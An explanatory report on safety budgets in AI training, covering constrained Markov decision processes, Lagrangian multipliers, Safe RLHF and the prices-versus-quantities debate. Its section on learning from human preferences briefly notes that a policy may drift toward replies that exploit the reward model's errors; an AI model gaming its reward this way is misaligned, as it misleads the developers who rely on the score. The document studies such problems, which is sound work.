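# Safety budgets in AI training: maximising performance under a limit on tolerated violations

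## What a safety budget is

A safety budget is a stated amount of harm that a developer tolerates from an AI system while training it to do its task as well as possible. Safety budgets are used in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning restricts what the system may do to earn that score, and a budget is one of the most common restrictions. Engineers developed the mathematics for problems such as running telecommunications networks. Researchers later applied it to simulated robots and, since 2023, to the language models behind chat assistants.

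### One question, three ways to handle it

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a question about how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which both a fireworks crew and someone building a bomb would need to know. OpenAI's model o3 gave a full technical answer when the question was worded neutrally, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. The same detail makes the answer both useful and dangerous, so guessing the asker's intent doesn't settle how much to tell them.

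In this invented example, an assistant chooses between two replies. General safety advice scores 4 for helpfulness and does no harm. Full instructions score 10 but count as one violation, meaning one unsafe reply. If the assistant gives the full instructions in a share p of cases, its helpfulness averages 4 + 6p and its violations average p per reply.

The developer could subtract a penalty of w points for each violation. Training then maximises 4 + (6 − w)p. The best policy always gives the full instructions if w is below 6 and never gives them if w is above 6.

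If no harm is allowed, p must be zero. Average helpfulness is then 4, and it would still be 4 if the full instructions were worth a thousand points.

The developer could instead allow a fixed rate of violations, such as one in ten replies. The best policy then sets p to 0.1 and reaches an average helpfulness of 4.6. The developer doesn't have to decide how many points of helpfulness a violation is worth, but the assistant gives out the full instructions one time in ten, because training uses the whole allowance whenever more violations would increase helpfulness. Such an allowance is absurd for bomb-making, where a prohibition fits better, but it may be quite reasonable for tactless replies or a warehouse robot that occasionally scuffs a wall.

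OpenAI's own remedy, used in GPT-5, doesn't exactly match any of these. Yuan and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and separately for safety, then train on the product of the two scores. A severe violation scores zero however helpful it is, and a borderline reply loses part of its score. This is closer to a penalty than a budget because it doesn't specify an acceptable number of violations.

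### The terms and the formula

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or replies, usually at random with certain probabilities. In the example above, p describes the whole policy. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, and here it measures helpfulness or success at a task. The *cost* is a separate number that measures harm or rule-breaking. The *threshold*, written d, is the size of the budget.

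The budget usually applies to an *expected value*, the average over very many repetitions, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A policy that produces a reply of cost 1 with probability 0.1, and a reply of cost 0 otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.1, although no single reply has that cost.

Most tasks take more than one step. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process. At each step the system finds itself in some state and the policy picks an action. The action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost and a threshold. For an episode of T steps, an episode being one run from start to finish, the problem is:

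$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

In words, the problem is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. Here π is the policy, and 𝔼 with π beneath it means the average over the episodes that policy produces, which vary with its own random choices and with chance events around it. The sums add up the reward r and the cost c over every step t. A policy that keeps within the limit is *feasible*. If no policy is feasible, the problem has no solution, and the developer must raise d or change the task.

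*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general version with several costs, each with its own limit. A robot could have one budget for collisions and another for wear on its joints. The paper also multiplies the weight of each successive step by a factor slightly below 1, so the distant future counts for less.

In the 2019 OpenAI paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes in cluttered spaces. Any step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a marked hazard or knocking a vase, counted as 1 towards the limit, d. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and d was 25, so a robot could spend 2.5 per cent of its steps, on average, doing something unsafe. The paper describes this limit as a hyperparameter, a setting that humans select before training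 starts.

Cost appears only in the constraint, so with d at 25, a policy that averages 3 unsafe steps gets no credit over one that averages 24 if both earn the same reward. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That seems right for scuffed vases but is harder to accept for harmful advice, where each case avoided is presumably still worth something.

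### How language models learn from human preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, so developers learn the score from people, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to imitate example replies. People then compare pairs of its replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. In the common version, the predicted chance that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, and about 88 per cent for a reply that scores 2 points higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score well.

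Left to itself this last stage goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy may drift towards replies that exploit its errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard correction:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a reply and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from that copy. To compute it, one takes replies from the new policy and averages the natural logarithm of how much likelier each has become. A reply that is ten times as likely as under the reference model counts as about 2.3 in the average, and the constant β converts this into points of reward. In effect, as *From Approximation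 to Emergence* (2026) explains, the policy loses reward for favouring replies that were unlikely under the reference model.

A budget fits easily into this scheme. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows a common convention and treats each exchange as a single-step episode, with the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action. The sums in the constrained problem then disappear, and the task is to maximise the expected reward of a reply while keeping its expected cost at or below d. The cost comes from a *cost model*, another network trained on human judgements of harmfulness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *Safe RLHF*. They also kept the KL penalty, which is fixed in the sense of the earlier example because the developer chooses β beforehand.

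The average now runs over prompts as well as replies, so the same model can stay within a budget on everyday questions but exceed it on a set of prompts written to provoke violations.

### Four meanings of "tolerated violations"

Saying that "the system tolerates a small amount of harm" doesn't specify what the developer is counting. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven ways to write a safety constraint. For this report, they reduce to four quantities that a developer might limit.

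| What has a limit | Constraint | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 𝔼[C(x, y)] ≤ d | Harm scores, averaged over all replies, come to at most d |
| Frequency | P(violation) ≤ d | At most a share d of replies, or of episodes, contains a violation |
| Total over an episode | 𝔼[Σ c] ≤ d | Costs add up over a run, and the average total is at most d |
| Each single reply | C(x, y) ≤ d for every reply | No reply that the policy can produce scores above d |

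If every violation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average score equals the frequency of violations. With graded scores, the average no longer gives the frequency. The cost model of Dai and colleagues gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Nine replies at −1 and one at +9 average zero, so a policy can satisfy a limit of zero while a tenth of its replies are harmful.

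The frequency of violations and their total can differ greatly in long episodes. If one conversation in a hundred contains fifty violations and the rest contain none, the average total is half a violation per conversation, but only 1 per cent of conversations contain any. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a budget of 0.01 expected violations per episode guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains any. Under a budget of 25, as in OpenAI's robot experiments, every episode may contain some. Wachi and colleagues also list a stricter form of the total, in which every episode must stay within the limit, rather than just the average across episodes.

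When most people call an assistant safe, they probably have in mind a limit on each reply. Dai and colleagues also started there, requiring every reply to every prompt to score at or below zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average score because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee anything about all possible replies. The new limit allows individual replies to score above zero as long as the average does not.

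If cost can never be negative and d is zero, all four constraints amount to the same rule, a prohibition with no exceptions.

### From network contracts to chat assistants

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference for the mathematics, though work on such problems goes back at least to the early 1980s. It considers a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. Altman's examples came from communications. *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks in which each user has a contract guaranteeing bounds on delay and lost data as long as the user's own traffic keeps to agreed terms. Both parties had accepted those thresholds, but a company training a chat assistant has no such contract from which to take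 its threshold d.

For small problems with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. It does not work for neural networks with thousands of parameters or more, so in 2017 Achiam and colleagues proposed an algorithm that improves a policy in short steps. Each step considers only policies close to the current one and, among those whose estimated violations stay within the limit, picks the one with the highest estimated reward. They presented it as the first general-purpose method of its type to guarantee that the policy stays within its limits, or close to them, throughout training.

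Two years later Ray and colleagues proposed that the whole field adopt constraints as its standard way of stating safety requirements, and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for comparing methods. They also addressed the objection, which still has force, that constraints may just move the problem of specifying what people want. Someone has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe system. They answered that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs equally well. They also conjectured that a learned prohibition on striking people should carry over from one job to the next, whereas a learned reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. They concede, I think rightly, that somebody still has to judge what counts as harm.

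Safe RLHF (2023) trained a reward model and a cost model on crowdworkers' separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. Dai and colleagues described it as the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with training on human feedback. They enforced the limit with a *multiplier*, a weight on cost that training raises when the policy exceeds its budget and lowers when the policy is under budget. Robotics research had also moved towards multipliers. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts how Safety Gym exposed the limits of his own 2017 algorithm and led him to focus on them. New training methods for constrained problems continue to appear, including *CSPO* (2026) and *SGPC* (2026).

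## How a budget differs from a fixed penalty

A developer who wants few violations can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one, or can set a budget that limits violations and have the penalty adjusted during training until the limit is met. A budget acts on training like a penalty of one particular size, but the developer rarely knows that size beforehand, and it changes with the task. For some problems, no fixed penalty leads to the wanted policy.

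Suppose an assistant has two possible replies to a prompt. The safe reply has reward 1 and cost 0, the risky reply has reward 2 and cost 1, and the threshold d is 0.10. If the assistant gives the risky reply with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + p and its expected cost is p. The best feasible policy therefore gives the risky reply 10 per cent of the time and has an expected reward of 1.10.

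### The multiplier as a price

In harder problems the usual approach is to turn the limit into a charge. The *Lagrangian*, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, puts reward and cost into one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

L subtracts the multiplier λ for every unit of expected cost above d and adds λ for every unit below it. An imagined opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, which makes L equal to the reward. So the policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent is the feasible policy with the highest reward.

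The *dual problem* reverses the order. One finds the best policy for each λ, then picks the λ that makes the resulting value of L smallest. In the example, L equals 1 + 0.1λ + (1 − λ)p. If λ is below 1, the best p is 1 and L is 2 − 0.9λ. If λ is above 1, the best p is 0 and L is 1 + 0.1λ. The lowest value is at λ = 1, where both expressions equal 1.10, the reward of the best feasible policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, restate an earlier theorem that the two problems have the same value for constrained Markov decision processes in general.

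Economists call the λ found this way a *shadow price*. It is the reward gained per unit of extra harm allowed, or equally the reward given up per unit of harm avoided. The best reward at threshold d is 1 + d, so raising d from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.01 to the reward, and λ is 1. If d were above 1, the assistant could always give the risky reply without reaching the limit, so loosening the limit would add no reward and λ would be zero.

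If a budget restricts the policy at all, the optimal policy uses all of it. Suppose the best feasible policy had an expected cost below d, and a policy too harmful to be feasible earned more reward. The assistant could then follow the harmful policy in a small share of cases and the feasible one in the rest. This would raise its average reward and, if the share were small enough, keep its average cost below d, so the original policy could not have been the best feasible one. At the optimum, either λ is zero or the expected cost equals d, a condition called *complementary slackness*.

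The same penalty per violation, λ, applies to every prompt. If every risky reply counts as one violation but risky replies add more reward on some prompts than on others, the best policy gives the risky reply wherever the added reward exceeds λ, and the safe reply wherever it falls short. If the budget allows violations on a tenth of prompts, the assistant may give a harmful answer every time to the tenth where doing so adds the most reward.

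### Finding the right penalty

Under a fixed penalty of w per violation, the best policy again violates either always or never, and the switch from always to never now comes at w = 1. At that value, the shadow price, every p gives the same penalised reward, so the policy with 10 per cent violations is among the best, but the objective does not favour it over the others.

The KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its reference model, softens this jump. Let its weight β be 1, and let the reference model give each reply half the time. Write g for the reward gap, meaning the risky reply's reward minus the safe one's. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

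$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = g - w$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a risky reply. With g at 1 and no penalty, the assistant gives the risky reply 73 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, the odds must be one to nine, which has a logarithm of −2.197, so the developer needs a penalty of 3.197. This is also the shadow price in the new problem. Of that, 1 is lost helpfulness and 2.197 is the extra KL penalty for moving further from the reference model.

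Suppose the developer installs a new reward model that values detailed answers more, and the gap grows from 1 to 2. Retraining with the same penalty raises violations to 23 per cent, while retraining with a budget raises λ to 4.197 and keeps violations at 10 per cent. The table shows two further changes.

| Situation | Violations with a fixed penalty of 3.197 | Violations with a budget of 0.10 | λ that the budget needs |
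|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1, reference model risky half the time | 10% | 10% | 3.197 |
| Gap grows to 2 | 23% | 10% | 4.197 |
| Gap shrinks to 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 2.697 |
| Gap of 1, reference model risky 80% of the time | 31% | 10% | 4.584 |

A budget can allow more violations than a fixed penalty. When the risky reply becomes less useful, the fixed penalty reduces violations to 6 per cent, whereas under the budget the penalty per violation falls and the rate stays at the full 10 per cent. The budget's advantage is that the developer knows the average rate beforehand, at least on the prompts used in training.

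Ray and colleagues argued for constraints partly because of this problem. They said that designers have no formula they can check before training to turn a desired level of safety into the right penalty weight. The two-reply example has such a formula, but using it requires knowing the reward gap and how often the reference model gives each reply, and for a real assistant both vary with every prompt. If the weight is too low, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the system may learn nothing useful, because doing nothing is the surest way to avoid the penalty.

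They also objected that a weight which produces a safe policy by the end of training does not guarantee safety during training. Safety during training matters much more for a robot learning in a real warehouse than for one in a simulator. For the same reasons, they rejected methods that only make a system cautious about a single combined score, for example by limiting how much its reward varies. A reward that mixes task performance with safety can be steady and still come from unsafe behaviour.

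If safety has the saturation point they describe and 10 per cent is already low enough, the fixed penalty in the third row of the table reduces helpfulness with no useful gain in safety. If not, the budget misses the further reduction to 6 per cent.

### Prices and quantities

Economists have the same choice when they regulate pollution, with a tax per tonne or a cap on tonnes. Pizer, in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, puts the difference plainly: a tax fixes the marginal cost of compliance and leaves the level of compliance uncertain, while a quota does the reverse. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), showed that under complete certainty the two give identical results, and then asked which does less damage when the regulator must choose before knowing what compliance will cost. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost of compliance,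 s the rate at which that marginal cost rises as compliance increases, and b the rate at which the marginal benefit falls. Near the optimum,

$$\text{advantage of a price over a quantity} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2}\,(s - b)$$

A price is better than a quantity if s exceeds b, and worse if b exceeds s. One of Weitzman's cases for a quantity is a river about to become unfit for swimming, where a little more pollution would do great harm. Another is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where paying a set price per flight might bring too few.

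For a developer, compliance means giving up reward to avoid violations. Without the KL penalty, each avoided violation in the two-reply example gives up the same 1 point of reward, so s is zero, and a small error in the penalty moves violations from none to all. Weitzman warned of this problem when marginal costs, here the reward given up per avoided violation, are nearly flat. If each violation does the same harm however many there are, b is zero, and with the KL penalty in place a fixed penalty on violations is better than a budget. Had the developer known that a violation really does 3.197 points of harm, the rise to 23 per cent would have been the correct response to more useful risky replies, and the budget would have held back answers worth giving. A budget therefore makes most sense where harm climbs steeply beyond some level, or where the developer has better grounds for choosing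 a violation rate than a penalty.

The analogy has limits because Weitzman's formula compares orders that remain in force for a while. He noted that the choice between prices and quantities stops mattering if planners can adjust either one continually and producers respond at once. Training with a multiplier comes close to that, because it keeps adjusting the penalty until violations meet the limit. Once training ends, nothing adjusts, and a new mix of prompts can push a policy off its target whether it was trained with a budget or a fixed penalty. The formula also needs probabilities for the unknown costs. *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) revisits the comparison for climate policy, where Hill thinks nobody can justify such probabilities. Developers of new AI systems may well be in a similar position.

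### The case for stating a limit

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) extend the argument from reinforcement learning to deep learning in general. They say a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement.

Some problems with a budget can't be solved with any fixed penalty weight. In one example, training chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise the loss, cos x, while keeping the cost, sin x, no higher than d. As x grows, the loss falls and the cost rises, so the solution is the largest x that the limit allows. With d at 0.6, that x is about 0.64 and the loss is 0.8. A developer who uses a penalty instead minimises cos x + w sin x, where w is the fixed weight. The graph of this sum is a hump, so its lowest point is always at one end. If w is below 1, the result is x = π/2, where the cost is 1 and far over the limit. If w is above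 1, the result is x = 0, where the cost is zero but the loss is as large as it can be. If w is exactly 1, the two ends tie. Even the correct multiplier from the Lagrangian, 0.75 in this case, doesn't help, because with that weight the wanted x maximises the sum.

Training with an adjustable multiplier found the right x for every d that Ramirez and colleagues tried, but it needed a damped rule for changing the multiplier. With the plain rule, x swung back and forth around the solution or got stuck at one end.

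The cosine problem is more restrictive than most problems in reinforcement learning because the system must commit to one value of x. If it could choose at random, taking π/2 in 60 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest, its average cost would be 0.6, within the limit, and its average loss would be 0.4, half that of the best single x. A chat assistant can mix behaviours in this way because it draws its replies at random. The example therefore applies better to things that a developer fixes once, such as the number of connections kept in a network, than to an assistant's average rate of violations.

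Their argument about tuning carries over better. A penalty weight means nothing by itself, because it converts between quantities with different units, and a weight that suits one task or network may fail on another. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly argues that a value in any Markov decision process, such as 4.3, has no meaning outside that problem. A threshold, by contrast, is in the units of the thing it limits, so a developer can carry a limit such as "at most 10 per cent of replies" from one model to the next.

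Ramirez and colleagues measured the difference on a small classification task with 400 points in two equal classes. The classifier had to give the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent, or equivalently, at most 30 per cent to the second. A classifier that labels the points correctly averages about 50 per cent, so meeting the requirement reduces accuracy. The researchers tried 20 values of a fixed penalty weight, from zero to 100, then used the same values as step-sizes, which control how fast training changes the multiplier.

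None of the 20 penalty weights brought the average to the target of 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it between 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target. The five smallest failed because they changed the multiplier too slowly for the time available. Accuracy at the target was 84 per cent with the multiplier, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty weight that came nearest.

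This is good evidence that a step-size is easier to choose than a weight, but it doesn't show that no suitable weight exists. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at 1.83, between 1 and 2.15, two neighbouring weights in the search, and the paper says a finer search might have found a weight that works. The classifier was also tiny, and a full training run took under six seconds. *Safe RLHF* compares the two approaches on a language model.

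In a second experiment, the researchers searched for a penalty that would train a network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its connections. They tried a very small and a very large penalty, then repeatedly chose a value in between, and needed seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed one run. They also warn that overshooting a limit harms performance, but this experiment gives little support for that, because the network that kept only a quarter of its connections was still right on 99.97 per cent of its training examples. A multiplier added about 5 per cent to the time of a run in the classification task and under 2 per cent in the digits task, much less than the time needed for six extra runs.

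The most general argument for a budget concerns accountability. Suppose a company requires its model to produce no unsafe replies but trains it with a penalty. An engineer who lowers the penalty's weight to make the model more helpful has relaxed the requirement, though the change looks like routine tuning. With a budget, colleagues or outsiders can see and dispute an increase in the stated threshold. A threshold is also a limit that the finished model either meets or fails to meet.

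That argument is persuasive, but it depends more on publishing the threshold than on the training method. A company could announce a maximum violation rate, search for a penalty weight that achieves it, and report the measured rate. It would then be as accountable as a company that used a multiplier. A company that trains with a budget but keeps the threshold d private is not accountable to anyone outside it.

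### The case for keeping a penalty

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections to their position. The most serious is that a penalty sometimes describes the problem better than a hard limit does. Many quantities should be discouraged but have no level at which they become unacceptable. Others are rough stand-ins for what matters and have no obvious threshold. A hard limit on either kind sets a sharper boundary than the facts support. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection and recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements.

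Harmful language is hard to place on either side of that division. A law against explaining how to make nerve gas is plainly a requirement, so the aim of preventing such language looks non-negotiable. But a cost model's score is learned from people's judgements, and a limit on its average has no natural value, unlike a memory limit on a phone. The score therefore looks like the sort of proxy for which the paper's criteria would allow a penalty.

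Two of the objections are practical. A fixed penalty fits into ordinary training software, and with moderate tuning it often works well enough. Ramirez and colleagues answer that multipliers can use most of the same software, and that even an acceptable compromise fails if the requirement was firm. The first answer is fair for a single limit, but the second helps only a developer who has already decided that the requirement is firm.

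The remaining two objections concern whether the constrained problem can be solved at all. Training estimates the cost from small batches of examples, so the multiplier reacts to noise and may oscillate. Damping fixes this but adds settings to tune. A model can also meet its limit on the training data and exceed it in use. The paper's reply is that penalties suffer from the same noise and generalise no better. That is true, but a fixed penalty doesn't specify a maximum. Someone who reads "at most 10 per cent" will probably expect that limit to hold after release, and the training method alone can't guarantee that.

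### Can a single reward express a limit?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If that is right, a developer could in principle always build a safety limit into the reward, and constraints would be only a convenience.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that constrained problems don't fit that hypothesis. A Markov decision process with one reward always has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not. In the two-reply example, both policies that never randomise miss the target: one breaks the limit and the other gives up reward. Computing the right multiplier, building it into the reward and solving the resulting ordinary problem may not produce the wanted policy. At λ = 1 in the example, that policy is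 among the best for the combined reward, but so is every other policy. Szepesvári calls the belief that this method works the scalarization fallacy.

He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy wins equally often against a random player, but only random play leaves that player nothing to exploit. Similarly, the 10 per cent policy is the only one whose value wouldn't fall if someone chose λ again.

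A developer might prefer to avoid randomness, and Szepesvári grants that it's hard to defend when it decides what a customer sees. He reports that with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so a single budget needs randomness in at most one. But he also reports that if the developer rules out randomness altogether, even checking whether a feasible policy exists becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for all large problems.

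Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with more than one step. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer rooms while spending as much time as possible in a central room. From the centre it must move to one of the outer rooms, and from an outer room it can stay or return to the centre. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives each room a third of the time.

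In the weighted version, the robot earns a reward of 1 per step in the centre and a fixed weight per step in each outer room. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that room for ever. If both are exactly 1, all behaviour scores the same. No choice of weights makes the coin toss the only best policy. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot works, so that a room it has neglected becomes steadily more valuable. The robot then meets its requirements over time by switching between policies, none of which meets them alone.

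How much one reward can express depends on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if the goal is a single policy that doesn't randomise or depend on the past, some reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the right order. Training on a complex task almost never finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the worse ones correctly.

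They prove that, by that test, a single reward can replace several only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. A single reward can't express the goal of maximising one quantity while another meets a threshold, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy satisfies. In the example of the two replies, with a budget of 0.10, policies improve as p rises from 0 to 0.10, then get worse as they exceed the limit by more. Any single reward gives a policy the value a + bp for some constants a and b, which is a straight line in p and so can't peak at 0.10.

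In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove that a single reward can capture someone's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over from one step to the next. Constrained goals can violate two of the four standard axioms.

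A budget can violate *independence*, the condition that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third option C must be better than a coin toss between B and C. Suppose A and C are assistants that are always safe, and B gives the risky reply 20 per cent of the time. Under a budget of 10 per cent, A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. A toss between A and C produces no risky replies. A toss between B and C produces them 10 per cent of the time, which is within the budget, and earns more reward, so the preference reverses.

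The other is *continuity*, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A uses the whole budget, B is always safe and C is always risky. Any share of C, however small, takes the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than B. With no C, the mixture is just A, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

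Bowling and colleagues describe their result as neither a confirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis, and people can draw opposite lessons from it. A defender of single rewards may say that the reversals expose a fault in constraints, because it is odd to rank an assistant with 10 per cent violations above one that never takes a risk, but an assistant with 10.1 per cent below it. A defender of constraints may answer that some goals have a sharp threshold. For example, a company that has promised a regulator at most 10 per cent faces a different situation at 10.1. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) finds such thresholds in biology, where an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death within survivable limits. On this view, the axioms fail to describe some sensible goals.

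Defenders of constraints have the stronger case when the threshold represents a real limit, such as a contract term or a physical tolerance. If a developer chose 0.10 because it looked reasonable, it is hard to argue that the jump at the limit reflects anyone's considered preference, and the budget is better seen as a convenient way to control training.

The impossibility results matter less for language models because the KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. The objective is therefore no longer the expected total of a fixed reward, and its best policy normally randomises. In the two-reply example, the 10 per cent policy is the only optimal one at a weight of 3.197. A suitable fixed penalty exists, but the developer cannot tell what it is before training, or whether it will still be right for the next model.

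## How training enforces a budget, and how well it works on simulated robots

Nobody knows the right multiplier beforehand, so the usual method searches for it during training. On simulated robots, this often brings the finished policy close to its limit. It is much worse at keeping the policy within the limit during training, and the robots lose a large part of their reward.

### One round of training

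Training repeats the same four steps, often hundreds of times:

1. The current policy acts for a batch of episodes. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots, which is 30 episodes.
2. The program records reward and cost separately and works out the average cost per episode.
3. It adjusts the policy, making an action likelier if its reward minus λ times its cost was better than the policy usually gets in that situation.
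4. It changes λ by the step-size times the excess cost.

As a formula, the last step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

where η is the step-size and Ĉ the measured average cost. Without the maximum, λ could become negative and training would start to reward harm. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the manual of a software library, shows typical settings for robots: a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a step-size of 0.035. If the policy averages a cost of 50, the formula adds 0.035 × 25, or 0.875, to λ.

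The third step needs care when λ keeps changing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, estimate future reward and future cost separately, because a combined estimate would go out of date if λ changed rapidly. They also divide the whole update by 1 + λ, so that a large λ changes the update's direction without making it too big. When λ is 3, for example, reward has a weight of one quarter and cost has a weight of three quarters.

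Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out that step. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far the policy may move in one update, measured by KL divergence. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) achieves a similar effect more simply, by giving no credit for moving an action's probability beyond a set range. The versions with a multiplier added are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

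### What the step-size does

In the two-reply example with the KL penalty, the assistant should give the risky reply 10 per cent of the time, which requires λ to reach 3.197. Suppose λ starts at zero and the policy in each round is the best one for the current λ. The table gives the share of risky replies.

| Round | Step-size 5 | Step-size 20 | Step-size 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
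| 2 | 10.4% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 0.05% | below 0.01% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% | alternates between 4% and 16% |

With a step-size of 5, the first correction raises λ from 0 to 3.16, and later rounds close the small gap that remains. With a step-size of 20, the first correction raises λ to 12.6, and the assistant almost stops giving the risky reply. Recovery then takes five rounds because λ falls much more slowly than it rises. The violation rate can be up to 90 percentage points above the limit but only 10 below it, so λ can rise by up to 18 in a round but fall by at most 2. With a smaller budget, λ falls even more slowly, so an overshoot lasts longer.

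Close to the solution, a small increase in λ lowers the violation rate by 0.09 times as much, so each round multiplies the remaining error in λ by 1 − 0.09η, where η is the step-size. For a step-size of 5, this factor is 0.55. For 20, it is −0.8, so λ alternates between being above and below its target, by a little less each time. For step-sizes above 2/0.09, or about 22, the error grows until λ settles into a permanent oscillation or a less regular pattern. At 25, training alternates between two policies whose violation rates average exactly 10 per cent, but one of them breaks the limit, and a developer who stops training has to release one or the other.

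*Lagrangian Methods*, from the manual for OmniSafe, another software library, warns users about this sensitivity. A large step size or starting λ may lead to low reward, and small values may allow violations.

### Oscillation and damping

A real policy doesn't respond fully to λ each round, because PPO changes it only a little while λ keeps accumulating. Suppose the violation rate falls through 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over five rounds, with a step size of 5. λ rises by 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so it stands at 5 when the rate reaches the limit, well above the 3.2 needed to hold it there. The rate therefore keeps falling, and λ starts to come down only once the policy is under budget. By the time λ is low enough, the policy is too cautious, and the violation rate begins to rise again.

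Engineers call this kind of rule integral control, because λ depends on the running sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues recognised its signature in robot training, where λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They added a second term:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum (\hat{C} - d) + K_P\,(\hat{C} - d)\Big)$$

The first term is the old rule, with K_I as its step-size and the running sum kept at zero or above. The second is *proportional* to the present excess, so it falls to zero when the excess does. For the same five violation rates, K_I = 3 and K_P = 10 give λ values of 5.2, 5.1, 4.7, 4.0 and 3.0. The penalty is strong from the first round but eases off before the rate reaches the limit, and ends up near 3.2.

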